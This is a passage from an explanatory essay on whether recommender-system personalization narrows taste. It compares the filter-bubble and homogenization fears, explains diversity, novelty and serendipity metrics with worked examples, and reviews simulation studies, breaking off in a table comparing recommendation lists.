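# Does perfect personalization narrow taste, and what does generative content add?

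## What would it mean for personalization to narrow taste?

A recommender system is software that ranks or selects items for a user, such as songs, films, short videos or products, from records of behaviour. Most large platforms also personalize, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things because the software has inferred different interests for each. Critics have worried for more than twenty years that this narrows taste. That can mean a narrower range in what a platform shows people, what they play or buy, or what they are able to enjoy, either for one person or across a whole population. Some of these ranges can widen while others narrow.

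### How a recommender works

The cycle begins when platforms log plays, skips, purchases, searches and how long a person lingers on an item. They rely mostly on these records rather than on star ratings. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the next step as a scoring function, s(u, i, c), which estimates how likely a user u is to click, watch or buy an item i in a context c, such as the time of day or the device. The system sorts items by score and shows the top of the list. The platform then logs how the person responds, and the next version of the model is trained on that log.

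A catalogue may hold billions of items, too many for a computationally demanding model to score one by one, so large platforms choose recommendations in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on industrial recommenders, describes the usual process, in which a fast first stage picks a small set of candidates, a slower model ranks them, and a last stage reorders the result to serve aims such as diversity or revenue. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, point out that reordering cannot make the results diverse if the candidates are too similar.

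Collaborative filtering predicts a person's response from the behaviour of people with similar histories. If Peter likes three films, and the other people who liked those three also liked *Forrest Gump*, the system recommends *Forrest Gump* to him. Matrix factorization is a form of collaborative filtering that became dominant in the late 2000s, in the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It gives every user and every item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, and scores a user and an item by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the products. Sequence models take a person's history in order and rank items by how likely each is to come next. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) uses a well-known sequence model, SASRec, to pick its candidates.

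All of these systems learn from uneven data. People can respond only to items they have seen, so a listener who has never played a song may dislike it or may never have been shown it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. Popular items also collect far more data than obscure ones, and a model trained on that data tends to recommend popular items too often, which researchers call popularity bias.

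### Exposure, consumption and taste

Exposure is what a system shows a person, consumption is what the person then picks, and taste is what the person tends to enjoy. Each can narrow without the others, though people often use the words interchangeably.

A listener's exposure, consumption and taste can each narrow without the others. Suppose Maya likes jazz and heavy metal, and an update removes metal from her home page. If she searches for metal bands by name and plays and enjoys them as much as before, only her exposure has narrowed. Suppose instead that her home page stays the same, but she starts a job in a quiet office and plays only piano jazz for six months. If she still loves a metal record when a friend puts one on, only her consumption has narrowed. Finally, suppose that her home page and her plays both stay the same because she lets her usual mix run while she cooks, but she no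 longer enjoys the metal and just doesn't bother to skip it. Then only her taste has narrowed, and her listening log doesn't show the change.

The last case is probably common in music. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork at American music recommendation companies, writes in *Behind the Music Recommendation Curtain* (Musicology Now) that people in the trade distinguish "lean-forward" listeners, who search and click, from "lean-back" listeners, who have music on in the background and don't want to put in effort. Lean-back listeners' consumption closely follows exposure, so it is weak evidence of their taste. Seaver also found that the people building these systems had hardly any theories of taste, though he had expected strong ones. They tried to build software open to whatever reason a person might have for liking a song. A platform can count what it showed and what people played,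 but it has to infer their taste.

### Private niches or the same hits

The fear of isolation grew out of a hopeful idea. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined software that would read every news wire and assemble a newspaper "printed in an edition of one" (transcribed in Elon University's *Chapter 12*), which he called The Daily Me. But he expected people to want a different paper on Sundays. A second passage in the Elon University collection describes this paper, The Daily Us, as having more serendipity (unexpected but welcome finds), and proposes a knob for turning personalization up or down.

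The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the Daily Me as a warning. In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) imagined people with unlimited power to design what they see and hear, and argued that they would lose encounters they had not chosen in advance and experiences they shared with others. He was concerned about democracy, but one of his examples was a website for "Me Music", a radio station that each listener builds. In a later exchange with the journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed his book, Sunstein called the Daily Me a thought experiment (Sunstein and Fallows, 2002). He thought many people were using the internet to narrow their horizons, but said he had not suggested that most were.

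Eli Pariser, an internet activist, gave the fear its best-known name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). In an extract reprinted in Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, he describes "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person and similar people have done, and build a separate universe of information around each user. He argues that even a golf channel has other viewers, but a person is alone in a filter bubble. Sunstein's consumers pick their own filters, whereas in Pariser's account the software infers the filter out of sight and nobody decides to enter the bubble. Pariser's account is much closer to how present-day recommenders work.

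The opposite fear, which Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at The New Yorker, sets out in his book *Filterworld*, is that culture becomes more uniform. In a radio interview, Fresh Air's *How social media algorithms 'flatten' our culture by making decisions for us* (2024), he argued that feeds make audiences passive by serving them things they are unlikely to click away from, and that feeds also put pressure on the people who make culture. A musician who needs TikTok to find listeners, for example, puts the catchy hook at the start of the song. Chayka also kept finding coffee shops with the same white tiles, reclaimed wood and fiddle leaf figs in Tokyo, Los Angeles, Copenhagen and Berlin, although no chain had imposed the design.

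The cafés are a good illustration but rather poor evidence, because Chayka found them by searching an app for "hipster coffee shop", which would turn up similar places even if most cafés differed. He later said in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 663* (2026) that platforms encourage creators to behave in similar ways to reach an audience, but do not dictate what the work looks like. He also granted that taste was "never totally organic", since record executives and museum curators steered it before feeds did.

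Sameness can mean that everyone consumes the same few hits, as popularity bias would cause. It can also mean that people consume many different works that resemble each other. For example, listening could be spread evenly over ten thousand songs that all open with the same kind of hook.

To compare the two fears it helps to separate individual diversity, how varied one person's exposure or consumption is, from aggregate diversity, how evenly the consumption of a whole population spreads over items or categories. With a million listeners in a million different niches, aggregate diversity is very high and every single diet is narrow. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, add the distance between one person's consumption and another's, and cross it with the range within each person's. For two listeners, Ana and Ben, the possibilities look like this:

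| | Each listens narrowly | Each listens widely |
|---|---|---|
| They differ | Ana plays only metal, Ben only jazz | Ana plays metal, folk and dub; Ben plays jazz, opera and techno |
| They are alike | Both play only this week's hits | Both play the same mix of metal, jazz, folk and opera |

Pariser fears isolation, the upper left cell, and Chayka fears sameness, the lower left. Individual diversity is low in both, so evidence that each person consumes a narrower range is not enough by itself to distinguish them. Aggregate diversity is also ambiguous by itself. If genres sit on a numerical scale and everyone consumes the same amount, the variance of the whole population's consumption equals the average variance within people plus the variance between their averages. The same total can therefore come from people with broad tastes and similar averages or from people with narrow tastes and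 different averages.

It also follows that fixing one problem can worsen the other. If a recommender draws everyone toward the middle of the range without broadening what each person consumes, people become less isolated but more alike. Recommenders based on past consumption did roughly this in a computer simulation by Anwar and colleagues. Chayka raised versions of both complaints on Fresh Air, saying that feeds make culture uniform and leave people unable to tell what anyone else is seeing. Both can be true, because a million people can watch the same clip without knowing that the others are watching it.

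### What "perfect" could mean

A perfect recommender might be one that predicts a person's next choice without error. Much of the field has worked toward that standard since the Netflix Prize, which judged entries on predictive accuracy. But perfect prediction would not determine how attention divides among works. De Pasquale and colleagues note that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list even when every score is correct, so a song that scores slightly below another may go almost unheard.

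Alternatively, a perfect recommender might suggest what a person would come to value. The two standards can easily conflict. Someone who would never choose a three-hour film in a language they don't speak may count it among their favourites after watching it. A system that leaves the film off the list has predicted their choice correctly but failed to recommend something they would have valued.

In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser called the things people "Like" on Facebook a poor proxy for what they would like to see, let alone what they need to see. He also gave the example of Netflix, which favors a film that a viewer will rate four stars over one with an even chance of five stars or one. He blamed the company's error measure, root mean squared error, but that only measures how far predicted ratings fall from real ones. Any system that ranks by expected rating will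 put the safe film first, because the gamble averages three stars. To prefer the gamble, one has to believe that a five-star film is worth far more than its one extra star, or that finding out is worth something in itself. Both beliefs are reasonable, since a great film may give the viewer a director to follow for years, while a bad one wastes only an evening. But they are judgments about value, which a system cannot get from predicting ratings more accurately.

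The more generous standard is hard to apply because no log records what a person would have come to love. There may not be one answer. The same listener might end up content after a year of opera or a year of techno, but with different tastes. Platforms can optimize for long-term satisfaction or retention as a proxy, though De Pasquale and colleagues observe that sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult.

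Neither standard makes breadth good in itself. Bengani and colleagues acknowledge that some users may be satisfied with a small set of popular artists while others value exploration, and they expect people who have kept to specific interests to be less happy with diverse recommendations. Someone who has tried many kinds of music and settled on Baroque loses little when an app stops offering hip-hop. Counting genres would also miss the variety among four hundred different cantatas.

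The worrying case is a person who would have loved something but never came across it. That person's log can look just like the contented Baroque listener's, narrow and steady with few skips. A fall in diversity is therefore a reason to ask what people missed, but showing that they lost anything takes further evidence.

### Two senses of "generative"

In recent research, "generative" refers to two different kinds of system. *Generative Recommendation* (2023) used it for systems that make new items. It argued that existing catalogues may not hold what a person wants, so AI should produce it, guided by clicks and plain-language instructions. A month later, *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023) used the word for a new way of finding existing items.

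A generative recommender, in the sense that *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* helped establish, generates the identifier of an existing item rather than new content. Each item in the catalogue has a semantic ID, a short string of codes that reflects what the item is like, so related items can share codes. The model uses a person's history to produce the codes of a likely next item one at a time, each conditioned on the codes before it, much as a language model produces words. In *HASTE* (2026), an ID consists of four codes, and the system finishes by looking up the catalogue item they belong to. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IDs That Mean Something*, call generative recommendation perhaps the most prominent use of semantic IDs in recommendation. *PLUM* (2025) describes a system of this kind that YouTube has launched, which recommends videos people have already uploaded.

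Tailored generation makes a new song, image, video or text to fit one person's inferred or stated preferences. *TailorMind* (2026) builds a profile from a person's behaviour and generates content from it. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) applies the idea to video at industrial scale, and criticizes semantic-ID models for still drawing on a static pool of content.

The term "generative recommendation" causes confusion because some authors use it both for choosing existing items and for creating new ones. In *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) count any recommender that uses a generative model at some stage, whether to pick a film or to create a "virtual item". Checking whether the item existed before the system responded to the user settles most cases, but not all. The design in *Generative Recommendation* includes an "AI editor" that reworks existing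 items alongside a "creator" that makes new ones, and platforms were personalizing how they presented the same works well before that. Chayka recounts how an academic set up Netflix accounts with different viewing habits and found that the thumbnails changed to match. A sports fan might see a romantic comedy advertised by its one sports scene, although the film itself was the same for everyone.

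## How are variety, novelty and serendipity measured?

Most measures of variety take the share of songs or plays in each category, such as a genre, and use a formula to combine the shares into one number. For example, a listener's plays might be 40 percent pop and 20 percent each rock, jazz and folk. Researchers can apply the same formula to the songs a platform recommended, the songs one person played, or everybody's plays pooled together, so two studies that both report a fall in "diversity" may have measured different things.

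### Counting categories

The usual formula is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of category i, and the sum runs over all categories. Entropy is zero when one category has the entire share, and it peaks at ln n when n categories have equal shares. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) computed entropy for each user over Spotify's thirteen podcast categories, splitting a stream evenly among a podcast's tags when it had several.

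An entropy of 1.33 is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into the effective number of categories, exp(H), which is the number of equally popular categories that would give the same entropy. Four genres at 25 percent each give exactly 4, and the pop listener above gets about 3.8.

Both numbers depend on how narrow the categories are. A person who listens only to metal has an effective number of 1 if the catalogue treats metal as one genre, and perhaps 5 if it separates doom, thrash and other subgenres. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which filter bubbles looked stronger under more detailed classifications.

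People who play nothing also complicate measurement because their entropy is zero. A recommender that persuades more people to try a podcast therefore appears to raise diversity, even if the new listeners stick to one category. To avoid this, Holtz and colleagues looked only at people who had streamed something. The sign of their result depended on that choice, and they acknowledge that it prevents a clean causal interpretation, since the recommendations also influenced who streamed.

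### Measuring concentration

For whole populations, researchers often borrow measures that economists use for markets and incomes. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = Σ pᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of plays going to each category or item. It equals the chance that two plays picked at random belong to the same one. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is another measure of the effective number of categories or items. Because the shares are squared, the index responds strongly to hits and hardly at all to obscure works, so it might barely change if a thousand small artists lost their audience.

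The Gini coefficient compares every item's plays with every other item's:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of plays of item i, n is the number of items and x̄ is the average number of plays per item. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all items get equal plays, to almost 1, when one item gets all the plays. It doesn't measure how many items there are, since two equally popular songs score 0 and so do a million. It also depends heavily on whether unplayed items are counted. If two songs out of ten split all the plays evenly, the coefficient is 0.8 with the eight unplayed songs included and 0 without them.

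Catalogue coverage is a simpler measure: the number of items that a system recommends to at least one person, divided by the number of items in the catalogue. A system can reach full coverage even if it shows one hit a million times and each obscure song only once. Feng and colleagues list a version that counts categories instead of items. They also list the share of a person's most frequent genre, which doesn't account for the other genres.

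None of these formulas depends on which items have which shares, so if everyone switches from one hit to another next month, every score stays the same.

### Four listeners

Suppose four listeners each play 100 songs a week, 40 of them pop and 20 each of rock, jazz and folk. Their platform then introduces personalization, and each listener drifts towards a different genre, eventually playing 70 songs a week from it and 10 from each of the others.

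| | One listener, before | One listener, after | Group, before | Group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of genres | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| HHI | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Genres covered | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Each listener now plays a narrower mix of genres, while the group as a whole plays a more varied one. The group's plays are now split evenly, because each genre gets 100 plays, 70 from one listener and 10 from each of the other three. Coverage is unchanged because no listener gave up a genre entirely.

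When everyone plays the same amount, the group's effective number equals the typical individual's effective number multiplied by a factor for how much people differ. Before personalization, all four listeners listen alike, so the factor is 1 and the group's effective number is 3.8 × 1 = 3.8. Afterwards, the factor is about 1.56 and the group's effective number is about 2.56 × 1.56 = 4.0. The factor would reach its maximum of 4 if no two of the four listeners had a genre in common.

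A recommender can also increase each person's variety while reducing the group's. Holtz and colleagues imagine four users who each consume a different item until a recommender leads all of them to consume the same two. Each person's effective number of items doubles from 1 to 2, while the group's halves from 4 to 2.

The size of a change also depends on the formula. For one listener in the table, entropy falls by 29 percent, the effective number based on entropy by 32 percent, and the one based on HHI by 46 percent. A reported "10 percent drop in diversity" therefore means little without knowing which measure was used.

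### How far apart the items are

Measures based only on each category's share treat all categories as equally different from one another. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares one person who splits their plays between two Beatles songs with another who splits them between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Entropy and the Gini coefficient, applied to songs, give both people the same diversity score.

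Intra-list distance avoids this by averaging the distance between all pairs of items in a list:

ILD = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over each pair once

The distance d can come from genre labels, from how many listeners two songs share, or from an embedding. An embedding gives each item a list of numbers, called a vector, so that related items get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

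Anderson and colleagues used an embedding of this kind to compare recommended with self-chosen listening on Spotify. The company trained it on more than 850 million playlists, so that songs which people often put together end up close to each other, each with a vector of 40 numbers. The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, then takes two steps. It averages the vectors of everything a listener has played, weighted by plays, to get a centre μ. It then averages the cosine similarity between each play and that centre:

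GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the vector of song j and wⱼ is how often the person played it. A high score means the person is a specialist whose songs cluster tightly, so a higher score means less variety. In the four-listener example, if all songs within a genre had the same vector and vectors from different genres were at right angles, each listener's score would rise from 0.53 to 0.72.

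The GS-score mostly agrees with cruder measures. Anderson and colleagues found correlations of −0.77 with entropy over genres and −0.60 with a Gini coefficient over genres. The minus sign on the second suggests that their Gini coefficient rises with variety, unlike the standard one above. The GS-score is somewhat noisy, since the same listeners' scores in two consecutive months correlated at 0.72. Because the embedding comes from playlists, it reflects which songs people group together, so two songs that sound alike but belong to different scenes may be far apart.

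Less obviously, an average distance can rate a repetitive playlist as more diverse than a varied one. Suppose one playlist has five copies each of two completely different songs, at distance 1 from each other. Another has ten different songs, each at distance 0.5 from all the others. The first playlist has the higher intra-list distance, 0.56 against 0.50. The GS-score has much the same problem, because with vectors of equal length it depends only on the average similarity between plays.

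A low score on any of these measures also doesn't show whether the system or the person caused it. Feng and colleagues argue that existing diversity scores mix up confinement by the system with the person's own preferences. If 70 percent of what a metal fan plays is metal, a list that is 70 percent metal is what recommender designers call calibrated, but it will look narrower than a random one.

Their alternative uses a language model to simulate users. Some are told to seek out films or books beyond their tastes, and others to rely on the system. The score, called Bubble Escape Potential, divides the number of categories recommended to the explorers by the number recommended to the others. A ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate a severe bubble, since exploring made no difference. But a system that recommends at random would also score about 1, because it ignores what users do, and few people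 would call that a bubble. The ratio measures how much a system responds to users' behavior, so it needs to be read alongside an ordinary diversity score.

### Novelty and serendipity

Novelty in the technical literature usually means unpopularity. If a fraction pop(i) of users have clicked or played an item, its novelty is

novelty(i) = −log₂ pop(i)

The novelty formula gives a score of 1 to a song that half of all users have played, and 10 to a song that one user in 1,024 has played. It doesn't account for who receives the recommendation, so it misses that a very famous album may be new to a teenager and that a collector may have owned an obscure one for years.

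*The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) also distinguishes novel items from unusual ones. A new song can fit a listener's habits perfectly, and one they already know can be far from anything they normally play. The distinction matters for the debate over whether personalization narrows taste, because a feed can keep supplying new songs without leaving one style.

Serendipity adds the requirement that the person welcomes the find. The standard formula multiplies two scores for a user u and an item i:

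serendipity(u, i) = unexpectedness(u, i) × relevance(u, i)

Serendipity scores combine unexpectedness and relevance. Unexpectedness is typically the item's distance from the person's history, or its unpopularity, and relevance is a predicted or reported rating. Some researchers multiply the two parts and others add them, which can reverse the ranking of items. One published score adds them and gives relevance a weight of 70 percent. An entirely predictable item with perfect relevance then scores 0.7, while an item with 0.6 on both parts scores 0.6. Multiplication gives the predictable item 0 and the other 0.36.

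### What people report

Surprise is a feeling, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people. In *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?* (2019), Chen, Yang and colleagues surveyed users inside Mobile Taobao, a large Chinese shopping app. Each volunteer saw one product, picked by one of four algorithms, and rated statements about it on a five-point scale. Of the 3,039 people who joined, 2,348 remained after the researchers removed invalid answers and outliers. The survey could ask about serendipity directly because Chinese has an everyday word, *jingxi*, for a pleasant surprise.

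Timeliness predicted felt serendipity best, with a standardized weight of 0.37, ahead of relevance (0.26), unexpectedness (0.23) and novelty (0.18). The usual formula for serendipity leaves timeliness out. Felt serendipity predicted satisfaction. Of the four recommendations, people found the app's most-clicked product the most unexpected and the least satisfying, so a recommendation can be surprising simply because it's a bad fit.

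The paper describes these links as causal, but the evidence for that is weak. The same people answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who feels good about a product will tend to rate it highly on everything. "Pleasant surprise" also implies approval, so it is bound to correlate somewhat with satisfaction.

Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, asked 475 users of the recommendation site MovieLens about films they had recently rated, and collected 2,146 sets of answers. They combined two meanings of novelty with four of unexpectedness to get eight definitions of serendipity. One definition, for example, required that the user first heard of the film from MovieLens and that it differed from what they usually watch. Only 14 percent of the sets of answers met at least one definition.

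Under seven of the definitions, people were more likely to say that a serendipitous film had broadened their preferences, but serendipity did not significantly raise satisfaction under any of them. People were less satisfied with films they had not expected to enjoy, even though everyone in the sample had rated these films at least 3.5 stars out of 5. That cut-off may explain part of the disagreement with the Taobao findings, because serendipity could add little satisfaction if nearly everyone was already glad to have watched the film. The answers about broadening are more relevant to narrowed taste, though they rely on memory and on people's own account of how they changed. Kotkov and colleagues also warn that something about these films other than serendipity could have broadened people's preferences.

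The two surveys asked such different questions that their results are hard to combine, which is a common problem. Binst and Smets report that no validated questionnaire for serendipity existed, so researchers either wrote their own questions or borrowed a novelty scale from a general survey called ResQue. They define serendipity as a fortuitous encounter with something both refreshing and enriching, and offer separate scales for its different forms. To test the wording, they interviewed 27 people who had just browsed platforms such as TikTok and Spotify, and revised the questions after each round of nine. These interviews can establish that people understand the questions as intended, but not how the scales behave across thousands of users.

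### How well offline scores match

Most papers that claim to improve serendipity measure it with a score computed from logged behaviour, without asking users. Researchers call this offline evaluation. In *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared 22 scores that measure surprise or unpopularity with the answers of 11,429 people in a longer run of the Taobao survey.

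The scores matched people's own judgments poorly. The best of them correlated at 0.13 with how unexpected people found a product and at only 0.04 with felt serendipity, and most correlations with serendipity were slightly negative. The standard novelty formula, −log₂ popularity, had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how novel people said the product was.

The paper also reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.72 for its best combined scores. But those scores are multiplied by each person's own ratings of relevance and, in the strongest versions, timeliness, so a researcher who has only a log can't compute them. The correlations show that people's answers to related questions go together.

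In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested four more elaborate offline scores on the Taobao and MovieLens data, and none correlated above 0.06 with users' answers. They then gave language models a person's recent history and asked the models to rate the recommendation as that person would. GPT-4, given no examples, reached a correlation of about 0.11 on both datasets. The best combination of several models and extra data reached 0.20 on Taobao and 0.22 on MovieLens.

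A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and Kang and colleagues found it by searching through many combinations, which tends to overstate the best result. The MovieLens target was also an average of three answers about unexpectedness, because that survey had no direct question about serendipity. Noise in short surveys must explain some of the low correlation, and newer models may well do better than GPT-4. For now, an offline "serendipity" gain is best read as a change in popularity or in distance from a person's history, and as weak evidence that anyone was pleasantly surprised.

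### When every item is new

Tailored generation makes measures that count items misleading, because they treat near-identical items as different. Suppose a platform makes one song for each of a million listeners, all the songs are the same ballad with a different name in the chorus, and each listener plays their song once. All four measures would rate this catalogue as highly diverse. The HHI is 0.000001, the Gini coefficient is 0, and catalogue coverage is 100 percent. The novelty formula gives every song about 20, the highest value possible with a million users.

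Distances based on shared audiences also fail when each song is made for one listener. An opera and a techno track made for the same listener would have a distance of 0 because their audiences are identical, while two copies of the same ballad made for different listeners would have a distance of 1 because their audiences don't overlap. Spotify's playlist embedding would have no playlist data to use, since nobody else has put these songs in a playlist. Genre labels still work if someone attaches them, but they wouldn't show how similar the songs within a genre are.

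The way out is to compare the content itself, with an embedding computed from the sound, the image or the text. One can then take the average distance between items, with the weakness described above, or use the Vendi score, which the computer scientists Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022. It is an effective number that allows for similarity. For n items, one fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair, with 1 for each item compared with itself. One divides the table by n and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and act as the shares of independent directions of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

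Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all items are identical, the score is 1, and if no two have anything in common, it is n, the number of items. When items in the same genre count as identical and items in different genres as unrelated, the score equals the effective number of genres, so for the four listeners it again falls from 3.8 to 2.6. It also ranks the two ten-song playlists sensibly, with 2.0 for the one that repeats two songs and 5.3 for the one with ten moderately different songs.

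The Vendi score depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose an embedding based on sound gives every pair in a set of 100 generated songs a similarity of 0.95. The Vendi score is then about 1.5. If an embedding based on lyrics gives every pair a similarity of 0.5, the same songs score about 19. Both scores are valid, because songs can sound alike and have different lyrics, but a researcher who reports only one is choosing which kind of similarity to count.

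Some embeddings give high similarities to almost any two songs, so a low variety score doesn't show that generated music is unusually uniform. Researchers need to compare it with the score for the same number of human-made songs in the same embedding, and preferably in a second embedding that captures different features. They also need to measure variety both within each listener's songs and between listeners, because the hundred songs a system makes for one listener may vary a good deal and still closely resemble the hundred it makes for everyone else.

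## Why might accurate recommendation narrow taste, and why might it not?

Theorists have studied this question with models, mostly computer simulations in which invented people choose from an invented catalogue. Recommendation narrows consumption in some models and widens it in others, mainly because theorists make different assumptions about whether tastes change while a system learns them and what people choose without recommendations. Researchers can check both assumptions against how real people behave.

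### Sameness from prediction errors

The best-known early model of how recommendation affects hits comes from *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009). It simulated shoppers and products, and collaborative filtering made sales less diverse, as measured by the Gini coefficient.

A shop with two equally good records shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 percent of buyers choose by their own taste and split evenly, while the other 30 percent buy whatever the shop recommends. If the shop recommends the record that has sold more so far, luck in the first few sales decides which record that is. That record then gets 65 percent of all sales, with 35 percent coming from the independent buyers and 30 percent from the followers.

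The buyers may still feel that the shop introduces them to a wider range of items, and they may be right. Fleder and Hosanagar show that individual diversity can rise while aggregate diversity falls, as in the earlier example where a recommender leads four users to the same two items. They also show that the outcome depends on basic design choices, so recommenders don't inevitably cause concentration.

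The result depends on the system favouring past sales and on enough people following its recommendations. One can test this mechanism by checking whether early luck has lasting effects. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues in which people listened to songs and decided whether to download them. Gaps in the songs' success widened when people could see how popular each song was. This supports the idea that people follow the crowd, though the experiment didn't use a personalized recommender.

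Training data is a second source of sameness. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies systems that train on behaviour their own earlier recommendations influenced. Its simulation has 100 users with fixed tastes and adds ten new items every round. Each user picks one item per round and never picks the same item twice. They choose the item with the highest score, which is how much they expect to like it multiplied by n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the recommended list. A user therefore picks the second item over the first only if they expect to like it 1.7 times as much, and the tenth over the first only if they expect to like it 6.3 times as much.

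Chaney and colleagues compared several recommenders with an ideal one that ranked items by how much each user would truly enjoy them. They measured sameness with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each played ten songs, and five of those songs are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

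When the recommenders trained only once, similar users briefly became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender. When they retrained every round, all except the random recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. This effect grew with continued retraining, and users got no extra enjoyment from it. Users who enjoyed their items less than others did had generally also become more like their nearest neighbour.

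The users in this simulation defer heavily to the list, although Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other position effects. The users also know, on average, 98 percent of each item's value before they try it. A recommender can give them almost no useful information, so it isn't very surprising that it failed to make them happier. Because everyone consumes exactly one new item per round, the simulation shows that people grow alike, but not that any one person's range of genres shrinks.

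A platform could test for this loop by training two copies of its recommender, one on the raw log and one with less weight on plays the system itself made likely. If the loop matters, people who use the corrected copy should overlap less in what they play and be at least as satisfied. Chaney and colleagues tried similar weighting in a preliminary simulation and found both effects.

In both models, inaccurate recommendations cause the problem. A system that correctly estimated how much each person would like each record would not favour one just because it got lucky, and Chaney and colleagues count only the sameness beyond what ideal recommendations would produce. Both models give good reasons to worry about existing recommenders, but they imply that greater accuracy would help.

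### Accurate recommendation of fixed tastes

Anwar and colleagues included a perfect recommender in their simulation, and it did narrow each person's consumption. Every item in their model has a quality q, which everyone values, and a genre g, which is a position on a line. Every person has a favourite position p. The enjoyment a person gets from an item is

U = q − |p − g|

In a simulation by Anwar and colleagues, users without recommendations have only noisy impressions of each item's quality and genre, while users with a perfect recommender know both exactly. The simulation ran 15 times for each type of recommendation, with 1,000 users and 100 rounds per run and five new items per round. Compared with no recommendation, perfect information narrowed the range of items each user consumed and made different users' consumption less alike, which is the pattern Pariser feared.

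Accurate recommendation might narrow taste because people who lack information make mistakes, and mistakes add variety. Suppose Ana's enjoyment of an album equals its quality minus its distance from her favourite position, which is 0. A metal album at position 1 with quality 6 would give her 5 units of enjoyment, and a folk album at position 4 with quality 8 would give her 4. If she wrongly places the folk album at position 2, she expects 6 units from it and plays it. With perfect information she plays the metal album instead, so her range is narrower and she enjoys herself more.

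Telling people only the true quality of items had the opposite effect. People then chose good albums further from their usual tastes, so each person's range widened and different people's choices became more alike. Recommenders based on past consumption left the average range about the same, but the range widened for people with unusual tastes, as the system drew them toward popular genres, and shrank for people who already liked those genres.

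Perfect information narrows what people consume only if each person has one favourite kind of item and no desire for variety itself. If Ana loved both metal and opera, accurate recommendations could send her to both. Researchers could test this account by looking at what people stop consuming when recommendations improve. If they mostly drop items they used to rate poorly, they are making fewer poor choices, as in the simulation, whereas dropping items they had rated highly would suggest another cause.

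Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, also model missing information but get the opposite result. Their simulated users judge items partly by their experience of similar ones. Even without a recommender, these users consume increasingly similar items, a pattern earlier research had found in real behaviour. Recommendation weakens this tendency, but it also makes what different users consume more alike.

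Suppose a listener can play one jazz album or one opera each evening. She knows that jazz gives her 7 out of 10. She thinks an opera is equally likely to give her 3 or 10, which averages 6.5, so she plays jazz every night and never finds out which operas she would love. A recommender that predicts her reactions correctly would recommend the opera on the half of evenings when she would give it a 10. Her average enjoyment would rise from 7 to 8.5, and she would listen to two genres instead of one. But if a few operas please nearly everybody, the recommender will also suggest those operas to many other listeners, which is one way people could become more alike.

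So accurate information narrows Ana's listening, because she strays when she is uninformed, but broadens the jazz fan's, because she otherwise sticks to what she knows. Which case is more common probably varies by medium, since trying an unfamiliar song takes three minutes and trying an unfamiliar novel may take a week. Researchers can find out by asking people how much they expect to enjoy unfamiliar items, then having them try some. If people systematically avoid things they would have liked, recommendation could broaden what they consume. Aridor and colleagues also recommend collecting data on people's beliefs, which ordinary platform logs don't include.

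Recommenders also make titles easier to find, which can lead people to watch when they otherwise wouldn't have. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper about Netflix, presents a theory in which the average match between viewer and title can then get better or worse. Some viewers switch from a title they would have settled for to one they prefer, which raises the average. Others watch a title they only slightly prefer to whatever else they would have done that evening, which lowers it. Every viewer can be better off while the average match gets worse, so a fall in average ratings after recommendations improve doesn't show that the recommendations failed.

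There is also an argument that accuracy and variety conflict less than they seem to, because people consume only a few of the items on a list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) makes this case. Suppose a viewer wants a comedy tonight with probability 0.6 and a thriller with probability 0.4, and has an even chance of liking any particular film of the right kind. A service has room to recommend two films:

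| | Two comedies | One comedy, one thriller |
|---|---|---|
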